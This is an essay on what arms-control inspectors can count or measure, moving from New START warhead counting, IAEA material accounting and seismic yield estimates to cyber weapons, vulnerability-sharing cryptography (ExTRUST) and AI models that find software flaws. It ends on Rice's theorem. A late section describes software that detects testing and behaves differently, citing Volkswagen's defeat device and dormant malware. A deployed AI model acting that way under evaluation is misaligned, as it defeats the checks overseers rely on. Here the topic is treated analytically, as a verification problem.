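# Inspecting AI and cyber capabilities: what can be counted, located or measured

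## What did inspectors count and measure in earlier arms control?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, keep or test. Verification is the process by which a state judges whether the other parties are complying. A state can do some of this alone, with its own satellites and sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. The rest requires inspection, in which an outside party directly examines a site, object, record or program. For half a century, inspectors and analysts have counted missiles, weighed plutonium and estimated the force of underground explosions. It is a newer and much less settled question whether they could count, locate or measure anything comparable in computer code, in AI models or in the chips that run them.

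Most experience with arms control inspections comes from nuclear weapons agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) divides these agreements into three groups. Under the nonproliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make any, and international inspectors check their stocks of uranium and plutonium. In bilateral treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, capped their missiles, bombers and warheads. Test bans forbid some or all nuclear explosions, which sensors can detect from far away.

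### Counting missiles and warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) and its successor of 2010, New START, limited long-range nuclear forces: land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Both relied on counting rules, which are agreed conventions about what counts as one item under a limit. Under START, nobody counted deployed warheads directly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Each side counted the other's silos, launch tubes and bombers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to that type of missile. In most cases this was the largest number with which its owner had tested it. Fifty launchers for a ten-warhead missile therefore counted as 500 warheads, however many the missiles actually carried. Bombers were counted as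 carrying fewer weapons than they could hold. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads although it could carry up to 20, and a bomber without them counted as one although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. For missiles, it replaced the attributed warhead count with the number of reentry vehicles actually mounted on each deployed missile. Reentry vehicles are the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads on the way down. Each can hold only one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so counting the shells gives the number of warheads.

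A bomber, however, counted as one warhead regardless of its load. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count. According to the Congressional Research Service, the negotiators therefore needed an arbitrary number. The Federation of American Scientists (2010), which tracks nuclear arsenals, gave a more political reason, which was that the United States wanted to count the actual bomber weapons but Russia would not admit inspectors to the bunkers where it stored them. Under the rule, a base with 22 nuclear-tasked B-52s counted as 22 weapons, though hundreds might be stored there. The rule limited the aircraft, which inspectors could see, but put almost no limit on the stored bombs and cruise missiles.

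The parties also had to agree on when an item began to count and when it stopped. Under New START, a missile began to count when it first left the factory, and a submarine launcher when the submarine first entered the water. If the owner stored a missile in separate stages, the first stage counted as the missile. The owner could remove a silo from the count by filling it with gravel, or a bomber by cutting off its wing or tail at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint.

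Verification started from declarations. The two sides entered the numbers, types and locations of their weapons in a shared database, updated the figures every six months and notified each other when weapons moved. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. Unlike a total alone, these identifiers let an inspector detect a violation without knowing how many missiles the other side had, because a missile at a site where the database did not list it was a violation in itself.

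Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at operational bases. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, which the hosts could cover to hide their design but not their number. One missile is a small sample, so deterrence depended on choosing it at random. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, ten independent random picks would have had about a 65 percent chance of including at least one such missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

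START had gone further with mobile missiles, because American officials doubted they could track them well enough to count them. Each country could monitor the other's final assembly plant continuously. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through a single gate fitted with scales and other instruments. New START ended this monitoring and required only 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory. By 2010 Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and American officials worried much less about a hidden stockpile.

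The United States and Russia carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications in roughly the first ten years of New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Inspections stopped in April 2020 because of the coronavirus and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, promising to respect its limits but ending its part in the verification measures, according to the nuclear-security organisation NTI.

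New START, which had the best-developed counting system in arms control, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, so for now that system is a historical example. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia said it would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

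### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has a harder thing to count. Uranium and plutonium pass through a fuel plant as powders, pellets and solutions, and no gram has a serial number. So the inspectors check accounts. For each declared facility, meaning one that the state has reported to them, they compare the stock that the books predict with the stock that they measure:

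material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A gap may mean that somebody has diverted material to a weapon, or that the scales and chemical analyses are slightly off. To judge how large a gap matters, the agency uses the significant quantity, which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The amount allows for losses in processing and manufacture, so it is larger than the minimum a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, held about 6 kg of plutonium.

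The significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, is a planning convention. In 1977 an advisory group recommended values for it and for three related measures: the time within which inspectors should detect a loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the group called these values provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements. The guidelines are harder to meet at larger plants. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 8 kg, a full significant quantity, even if no plutonium has been taken.

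Accounting works as well as it does because, as Baker points out, obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and both are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The weak point has been sites that a state has not reported, because inspectors have no records to check for them. The earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. States then strengthened the rules so that inspectors could visit suspect sites much more readily. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, although few states are known to have seriously tested it.

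### Measuring an explosion from a distance

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. This was a threshold in the strict sense, a measured value above which an activity is banned. With nothing to count, each government had to infer the energy of an explosion deep in the other's territory from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

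An explosion sends out a pressure wave, and seismologists calculate a magnitude *m* from the first swings that it produces on their instruments. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y* in kilotons, approximately as

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *b* is around 0.8 and *a* depends on the test site. At the American site in Nevada a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock registers at about magnitude 4, so *a* is about 4 there and a 150-kiloton test comes out near 5.7. The logarithm turns small errors in magnitude into large errors in yield. A reading that is too high by 0.24 doubles the estimate, and the 150-kiloton test looks like one of 300.

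People usually quoted an uncertainty of a factor of two, which fed a long dispute. The Heritage Foundation's sceptical *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presented the treaty as basically unverifiable, because a lawful test at the 150-kiloton limit would occasionally register as 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test could also pass as lawful. A state would have had to keep its tests near 75 kilotons to avoid ever appearing to break the limit, and other states could have avoided false accusations only by waiting for readings near 300.

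Some of the error was systematic. Rock under some test sites absorbs seismic waves more strongly than rock under others, so a formula fitted to Nevada gives the wrong yield elsewhere. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued that analysts had not allowed for these differences and had used the wrong *a* for Soviet tests, which inflated the yield estimates and led to false charges of cheating.

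More cooperation could shrink the error. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined what seismic stations inside the testing country would add. It concluded that seismology could monitor even very small explosions with high confidence if the parties negotiated arrangements to reduce the uncertainty. The other option was to measure yield at the test shaft. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the American technique, CORRTEX, as the alternative to remote seismology. Engineers bury a cable close to the device, the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield. They have to be at the site before the explosion, so the method demands a lot of cooperation from a rival. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two governments had agreed on a protocol that allowed on-site measurement.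 Margins are still wide where a state offers no cooperation. Published estimates of North Korea's September 2017 test have ranged from 30 to 300 kilotons.

### Telling one missile from another

Inspectors sometimes took a measurement only to identify an object. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The two had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts, and inspectors told them apart with neutron detectors. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutrons around the launch canister differed. Inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister or learning how the warheads worked.

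In that case both objects were plainly weapons. More often, an inspector has to rule out a civilian use of the same technology. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied how far this problem explains the success and failure of arms control in general. They listed 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era, from firearms to cyber weapons, and rated each on two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, judging by the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. The second is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. This matters because inspecting a widespread technology may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

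Some technologies changed category over time, which is why the 24 technologies yield 29 cases.

| | Niche technology | Widespread technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States reached many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
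| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements, with narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

Long-range rockets illustrate the first property. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore demanded extensive inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989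 failed once the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table the dead zone. They place cyber weapons there for the whole period they study, 1969 to 2020. The only agreement in the zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems throughout. Nuclear technology is a useful comparison because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, yet states accepted intrusive inspection. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to nuclear technology's isolation, since a rival touring a reactor site learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

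I would not read the table as a law, because the ratings are the authors' own judgements, the dead zone has only five cases, and other influences on arms control, such as the balance of power, are held constant. The authors also extend the argument to AI, expecting military systems to look like civilian ones and to spread everywhere. They conclude that limits on military AI will run into insurmountable problems, and suggest that states restrict behaviour instead of possession. This is a forecast from the theory, since AI is not among the 24 technologies. Computer chips are not among them either, because the authors left out anything that can only be a component of a weapon, and they give the microprocessor as an example. They believe, though, that most of the technologies they excluded would also have rated as widespread and hard to tell apart.

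### Programs, models and chips

A program is a set of instructions for a computer, stored as a file. Anyone with access can copy the file in seconds at almost no cost. A trivial edit produces a file that does the same thing but has a different hash, the short fingerprint computers use to identify files. Nearly all programs contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that an outsider could use to make the computer do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that uses one. Many cyber weapons combine one or more exploits with separate code that does the spying or damage. An exploit no longer works on a machine once its owner has repaired the flaw.

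An AI model is also a file, but nobody wrote its contents line by line. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are set by training. To train a language model, computers have it predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and adjust the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

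Training and inference both use compute, which means computing work and the capacity to do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Most of this work takes place on AI chips, processors specialised for training and running models. Nvidia's H100 is a common standard of comparison. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity supply, cooling and network connections they need. Unlike files, chips and data centres are physical objects. Help Net Security holds that software leaves nothing to weigh or count, but notes that computing resources leave a measurable footprint.

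Earlier arms control dealt with objects whose properties made inspection possible, and an exploit, a set of weights or a chip can be checked for the same properties. The first is whether the object is discrete. Inspectors could count missiles and add up kilograms of plutonium, but it is unclear whether two copies of the same weights are one model or two, or what to call a copy that someone has trained a little further. The second is whether an outsider can distinguish the object from something permitted, as the neutron detectors distinguished the SS-20. The third is how long it takes to make. Inspectors have time to keep up with a factory that makes a few dozen missiles a year, but not with a programmer who alters a file in an afternoon. The fourth is how easily it moves. New START allowed a missile up to 30 days in transit between declared sites, and a state could still be in breach if the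 missile turned up at the wrong one. Weights can cross a border over a network connection within minutes, while a chip has to travel as freight and a data centre stays where its owner built it.

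## Can cyber weapons be counted or inspected?

No treaty limits how many cyber weapons a state may hold, and no inspector has the right to look for them. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), by Borghard and Lonergan, researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, gives four reasons: governments cannot measure each other's strength, cannot predict what new techniques will do, cannot tell whether a rival is complying, and would struggle to punish violations. Later writers have added more. The obstacles are not equally serious, and states have overcome some of them when controlling other weapons.

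### What would count as one weapon

In 2011 the US Department of Defense acknowledged that there was no international consensus on what a cyber weapon is. In *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, the international lawyer Roguski (2021) found that there was still none. He describes a cyber weapon as combining a means of reaching the target, an exploit, and a payload, which is the code that does the spying or damage. Attackers vary each part to suit the target. An unsuspecting employee carried Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, into the plant on a USB stick. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders hid their code in a widely used network management product, and the vendor's own update servers delivered it. These two cases share no standard type of weapon that a treaty could limit in the way START limited types of missile.

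The code is also only part of what a state needs. Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, describes a cyber capability as a combination of people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. A vulnerability is useful only if skilled operators can turn it into a working tool and deliver it to a target.

Negotiators can invent a missing definition, as they did for New START's bombers. But a bomber is a visible object to which they could assign an arbitrary number, and a rule that counts one exploit as one weapon has no such object. The total would also be a poor measure of strength. Borghard and Lonergan point out that many cyber tools, unlike a missile, work only against the particular systems they were built for. Ten exploits for a brand of office printer would count the same as ten for the controls of a power station.

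A narrower unit is the zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's vendor does not know about. In *Quo Vadis Cyber Arms Control?*, Schulze (2019) proposes regulating zero-days because their definition is fairly uncontested. Public databases list the flaws that vendors do know about, so investigators can establish after an attack whether it used a zero-day, even if they cannot identify the attacker. This is probably the best unit available, but it covers only a small part of the problem. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) write in *Verification in Cyberspace* that most attacks, including those attributed to states, use off-the-shelf tools and often known flaws. Benincasa notes that even if governments disclosed every flaw they found, attackers could still deceive employees or exploit badly configured systems.

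### Dual use, copying and decay

Companies attack their own networks to find weak points, using much the same tools as intruders. An inspector who found such a tool on a government computer would therefore prove nothing, as Reinhold and Reuter observe. Some intruders bring hardly any tools. Schulze describes attackers who use programs already on the victim's machine, such as PowerShell, which administrators use to manage Windows.

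Supporters of a cyber treaty answer that chemical weapons pose the same problem. Many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, yet nearly all states have banned the weapons and accepted inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on lists of dangerous chemicals, an independent inspectorate, and a rule that classifies a chemical as a weapon based on why someone holds it.

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter asked experts what stood in the way of an agreement and whether the methods of the Chemical Weapons Convention would work for cyber weapons. They sorted passages from the interviews by theme. The main obstacles they report are dual use, the spread of tools, constant technical change, the role of private companies, and the difficulty of defining weapons, verifying limits and attributing attacks. This kind of study can identify the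 problems specialists see, but it can't measure how much each one matters.

The interviewees disagreed about the chemical precedent. One saw no way to write prohibitions for cyberspace except by purpose, but admitted that purpose is hard to establish. Another said that such a rule is useless unless investigators can identify the perpetrators. A third pointed out that a military chemical programme has to produce hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent and fill munitions with it, whereas "on the cyber side it could literally be one laptop". That difference weakens the precedent considerably. Chemical inspectors can cope with dual use partly because quantity and equipment help to show what a plant is for, and a small team of programmers leaves no comparable evidence.

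Copying causes problems for almost every established verification method. Reinhold and Reuter compare cyberspace with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control. They find four kinds of restriction in the older agreements, each verified in its own way.

| What the agreement restricts | How inspectors check physical weapons | What happens with software |
|---|---|---|
| Where items may be | They locate the items and watch them, for example from satellites. | The owner can move a file or split it among machines in several countries. |
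| How many items a party may hold | They count and catalogue them. | Anyone can duplicate a file, and encrypted hidden storage can conceal it. |
| A measurable property | They measure or estimate it, for example by taking samples. | They could measure the size and activity of computing facilities, but not the weapons. |
| Who may receive items | They regulate trade and trace exports. | Files leave little trace, and civilian and military users need the same products. |

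Copying also makes it impossible to prove disarmament. An inspector can see that a bomber without a wing is out of service, but watching an official delete an exploit doesn't show the inspector whether other copies remain.

Reinhold and Reuter think measurement is the most promising of the four approaches. Inspectors outside a facility could record its power supply, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and number of maintenance staff. The security company Mandiant used such signs, including growing network capacity, to support its conclusion that a Chinese army hacking unit worked at a particular location. These measurements can reveal a large new facility but not what its staff are doing. Any limit based on them would also need regular revision, since a facility limited to 10 kilowatts will do much more computing in a few years than it does today.

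An exploit can stop working without its owner giving anything up, because vendors repair flaws. These losses are slow enough that half-yearly declarations like those under New START would keep up with them. Reinhold and Reuter cite a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that zero-day exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half. In any one year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stock. At that rate, about three quarters of a stock would still be secret after five years (0.943⁵ ≈ 0.75).

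The replacement of cyber weapons is harder to follow than their decay. Borghard and Lonergan point out that nuclear innovations took years and other states could often observe them, while new methods of cyberattack can appear with little or no warning. They fear that a cyber agreement would be out of date almost as soon as it was signed. Treaties can adapt to some extent, as when the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention revised its lists of substances. But a revised list helps only if the items on it stay recognisable until the next revision.

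### Opening the networks and showing the code

Programmers can write malicious software on almost any computer, so inspectors could not check only a few known sites. Borghard and Lonergan conclude that a government would have to open all its networks to inspectors. They find this unthinkable, because the inspectors would learn where those networks were weak. Roguski also expects no state to accept such inspections.

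Their argument requires that inspectors be able to rule out a hidden weapon anywhere. Nuclear inspectors have never had to meet that standard, even since they gained more access to suspect sites. The chemical convention also provides for visits to suspect sites. One of the Darmstadt interviewees recalled that, to make these visits possible, its negotiators developed "managed access", which lets the host restrict what inspectors see. A cyber treaty could in principle copy this arrangement, but inspectors would still need a reason to suspect a particular building, and the evidence would have to be there when they arrived. Both conditions are usually met for a large chemical plant but may not be for a file.

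National technical means do not solve the verification problem. A satellite can photograph a missile base without entering it, but the nearest equivalent in cyberspace is to break into the other side's networks. The victim could not tell whether the intruder was checking compliance, spying for other reasons or preparing an attack, so the monitoring might cause the crisis the agreement was meant to prevent. Schulze discusses proposals to scan internet traffic instead, using the American NSA's surveillance systems or filters like China's Great Firewall. He doubts that states would agree to this and warns that the drawbacks could outweigh the reduction in risk.

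The hardest obstacle to overcome is the need to keep the weapons themselves secret. Roguski argues that an inspector has to read a cyber weapon's code to inspect it. Once other states know the code, they can repair the flaw and update their security software to recognise the payload, which makes the weapon useless. Inspectors could count reentry vehicles under covers that hid their design, but they can't count exploits without seeing how they work. The details that would convince an inspector that an exploit is real, and different from the last one, are largely the details a vendor needs to repair the flaw.

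Roguski, citing testimony by an American admiral, says that states with disclosure policies tell vendors about around 90 percent of the flaws they find. The rest presumably go into stockpiles, and outsiders cannot check either share. One White House official called demands for immediate disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". The same flaws are also used in everyday espionage, so a limit on weapons would restrict intelligence work that, as Benincasa notes, governments have strong reasons to protect.

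### Rules for use and for exports

Supporters of a treaty answer most of these objections by arguing that nobody needs to count the weapons, because a treaty could instead prohibit certain uses, such as striking first or attacking civilian power supplies. Nuclear arms control had to limit weapons in advance because a single strike could do irreparable harm and might destroy the victim's ability to respond. Few cyberattacks would do either, so the parties could wait until after an attack to establish who was responsible. A joint body could do the forensic work for states that lack the expertise, much as the international monitoring system for nuclear tests supplies its members with seismic data.

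If this works, copying and hidden stockpiles matter much less, and inspectors can stay out of government networks. But the approach depends on attribution. Borghard and Lonergan grant that attribution has improved, but a state that detects a violation must still convince the other parties, and a long delay weakens any punishment. States also hire criminals to act for them, and some reuse a rival's tools to shift the blame to it, as Schulze describes. One of the Darmstadt interviewees thought verification would require a globally recognised way of attributing attacks. Schulze also lists collective attribution as a requirement for an effective agreement, partly because it would narrow the gap between states with strong and weak investigators. No international body for collective attribution exists, and a ban on use would leave the arsenals as they are.

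The experts in the Darmstadt study nevertheless leaned in this direction. ESMT Berlin, the business school where Pleil works, titled its 2024 summary *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves*. One interviewee thought an agreement on acceptable and unacceptable targets was realistic.

So far states have agreed only to voluntary rules. In 2015 a United Nations expert group agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour, which all member states later endorsed. One norm is that states should handle vulnerabilities responsibly. According to Benincasa, it sets no deadlines for disclosure and does not cover the vulnerabilities governments keep for espionage or war. The next round of talks failed in 2017, when China and Russia rejected references to self-defence and the laws of war. A broader working group reached consensus in 2021, and a permanent UN forum was due to start work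 in 2026. The Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools, has drafted more specific guidance on vulnerabilities, but that guidance is not binding either.

Export controls go further in one respect, since they apply to particular software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, extended its lists to "intrusion software" in 2013. The 2019 definition, which Roguski quotes, has two parts. The software must have been designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract data or change the normal course of a program so that outside instructions can run. Ordinary remote-access software is not usually designed to avoid detection, so it does not meet the first part.

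The definition shows that states can describe such software well enough to license its sale, but security researchers objected that it also covers tools they need for legitimate work. The arrangement is voluntary, has no verification system, and does not limit what members may develop or keep. Roguski doubts that it could become a model for limits on weapons, because governments willing to restrict sales to others want to keep using intrusion software themselves.

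Schulze has also sketched a scheme that would count vulnerabilities rather than weapons, treating them as a kind of pollution from the software industry. An authority would set an annual cap for each company based on its size and number of products, and a company with more than, say, 100 vulnerabilities in a year would have to buy permits for the excess. The scheme would count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found and reported, so a company that searched its own products carefully could end up paying more than one that did not look.

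### Records that could support a denial

A state suspected of an attack may want to show that it was not involved. Reinhold and Reuter propose a kind of record, intended for verification in general, that might help. Equipment at the edge of a network logs the sender's and recipient's addresses, the time and the amount of data for every connection, but not the content. Each entry carries a cryptographic signature that depends on the entries before it, so altering an entry later invalidates all the signatures that follow.

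Suppose a victim reports that an attack came from a particular network at 14:05 on a certain day. The accused state could open the part of its log covering that time, and an investigator could check the signatures and look for a matching connection. To protect privacy, the log could store only the part of each address that identifies the network, not the machine.

The signatures would show that nobody had edited the record, so an incriminating entry would be strong evidence. A clean record would prove little, because the signatures would not show that the record was complete. An intelligence agency could attack from a rented server abroad or over a line that the equipment does not monitor. It could also use Tor, a service that passes connections through a series of relays to hide their origin. The log might show that somebody had connected to Tor, but not what they did there.

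### Comparing stockpiles without revealing them

One proposal, *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023), deals directly with the secrecy of exploits. It describes a system meant to find the vulnerabilities that states have in common and reveal nothing else. The paper assumes that several states probably hold some of the same vulnerabilities without knowing it. A state that learns a rival also has a flaw has less reason to keep it secret, because the rival may already be using it and disclosure would protect both countries' computers.

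The states first need a common way to describe a flaw, so that two experts who find it separately write the same description. ExTRUST combines the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function. A computer turns this description into a hash, and identical descriptions give identical hashes.

The researchers built a prototype in which states exchanged hashes and looked for matches, with every state keeping a copy of a shared ledger, and found that it was insecure. A hash cannot be reversed, but a rival can guess what was hashed. A product with 50,000 functions and a catalogue of 1,000 types of weakness give 50 million possible descriptions. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and compare the results with the ledger, without the owner of the exploit ever knowing.

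The final design therefore keeps the hashes secret as well. It uses secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data hidden. For each flaw, a state enters the hash and two random numbers, called keys. One key means "match" and the other "no match", and only the state that chose them knows which is which. The calculation compares all the hashes and publishes one of the two keys for each entry.

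Suppose state A holds flaws P, Q and R, and state B holds Q and S. They agree that each list will have four entries, so that its length does not reveal how many flaws a state holds. A therefore adds one random dummy entry and B adds two.

| Flaw | Who enters it | Which key comes out | What the other state learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | A's "no match" key | Nothing about P |
| Q | A and B | Each state's "match" key | That both states hold Q |
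| R | A | A's "no match" key | Nothing about R |
| S | B | B's "no match" key | Nothing about S |

Both states can see all eight published keys, but A's keys are meaningless numbers to B. A recognises its "match" key for Q and knows that B has the same flaw. With three or more states, A would learn only that at least one other state had it. The governments can then consider reporting Q to the vendor, while P, R and S stay secret. The design sets the list length by finding the largest stock among the participants. With only two states, the one with fewer flaws would learn from this how many the other had entered. Using a generous fixed length instead prevents this.

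Reinhold and colleagues chose methods that remain secure even if every participant but one tries to cheat. They estimated the running time by timing a random calculation of the same size on a small group of servers. Two states with up to 1,000 flaws each would need about 7 minutes, and five states with up to 500 each about 31 minutes. Fifteen states with 1,000 each would need a little over eight hours, which is still acceptable for something governments might do once a week.

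The descriptions are a weaker point than the cryptography. If two experts classify the same flaw differently, the system misses the match. More detailed descriptions would cause more missed matches, but vaguer ones would produce false matches, which the researchers consider worse because a state might give up a flaw that nobody else had. They leave open whether experts working separately would write matching descriptions.

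The calculation also cannot show whether a state has been honest. A government can leave out its best exploits, or fill spare entries with guesses to find out what a rival holds. After a match, a state might even rush to use its exploit before the other side reports the flaw. ExTRUST could help willing states shrink their stockpiles, but it cannot verify a limit. If rivals rediscover each other's flaws about as rarely as the public did in the RAND study, most of a stockpile would never match anything, and the reductions would be small.

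### What changes when models find the flaws

Much of this reasoning assumes that finding vulnerabilities is slow work for a limited number of skilled people. Benincasa says cyber weapons are hard to control partly because they depend on skill, which is hard to restrict or locate. AI models can now do some of the work of finding vulnerabilities. Reinhold and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI was helping to detect flaws, and a model can search many programs at once and repeat the search whenever the code changes.

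A count of exploits is then a much poorer measure of what a state can do. One state might have 200 exploits and experts who find 20 more each year, while another has 10 and models that find 20 more each week. An inspector who managed to count both stocks would rank the first state far ahead. Ten weeks later, the first would have about 204 exploits and the second 210.

Old exploits would also lose value sooner, since rivals and vendors can search the same software with similar models. If outsiders found half of the remaining flaws every year, three in 100 would still be secret after five years, compared with about 75 at the rate in the RAND study. ExTRUST would then produce more matches, but each disclosure would weaken the owner less, because the owner could soon find a replacement.

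Access to capable models, and to enough compute to run them at scale, would be a better guide to a state's capability than its stock of exploits on a given day. This would partly help inspectors, because models run on chips that take up space and draw power, while a programmer's skill leaves no such trace. Dual use would remain a problem, since the same search can give an attacker an exploit or a vendor the information for a repair. A model's weights are also a file, as easy to copy as an exploit. A state that has found a flaw still needs a way to reach its target and people who know what to do once inside.

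## What can an inspection prove about a program?

A government that would never open all its networks to inspectors might still show them a single program, such as the software that controls a drone's weapons. The inspectors would need to establish what the code does, whether the machine runs the code they examined, and whether the code on the machine stays the same after they leave. These are separate problems, because inspectors could fully understand the code they were shown even if the machine runs a different version.

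### Reading and testing

Programmers write source code, which is text that a trained person can read. Another program, the compiler, translates it into machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Inspectors can search the source code for forbidden functions, but large programs have millions of lines, and programmers overlook mistakes in their own work for years.

AI models can now do some of this reading. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic with 21 known bugs in old versions of four software projects. All were logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. Given only the source code, the model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them. When the researchers told it which rule the code broke, as well as giving it the code, it found 20. A later model, Mythos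 5.2, found 15 without the hint. Memory explains part of these results, because recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model remembered.

The jump from 11 to 20 is good news for arms control, since an agreement would tell inspectors which rule to check. However, these bugs were accidents, and a programmer who wants to hide a forbidden function will try to make it look innocent.

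Inspectors can also run the program and watch what it does. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* points out that most testing can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one secret 64-bit number. A tester trying a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

A program can also detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 passed the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) laboratory tests because their software turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected a test. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly changes when a car runs on rollers. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

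DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the regulators discovered the software only after an independent analysis. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the exhaust during ordinary driving. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to detect such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

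The fraud was discovered because anyone with the right instrument can measure a car's exhaust outside the laboratory. Inspectors of military software could rarely make a similar check, because its owner would not let them observe it in operation. Help Net Security compares the problem to malicious software that stays inactive while security researchers watch it on an isolated test computer.

### What a mathematical proof can add

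Inspectors would ideally have an automatic checker that could examine any program and determine whether it will ever do something forbidden. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem states that if some programs compute functions in a given set and others do not, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes belongs to that set.

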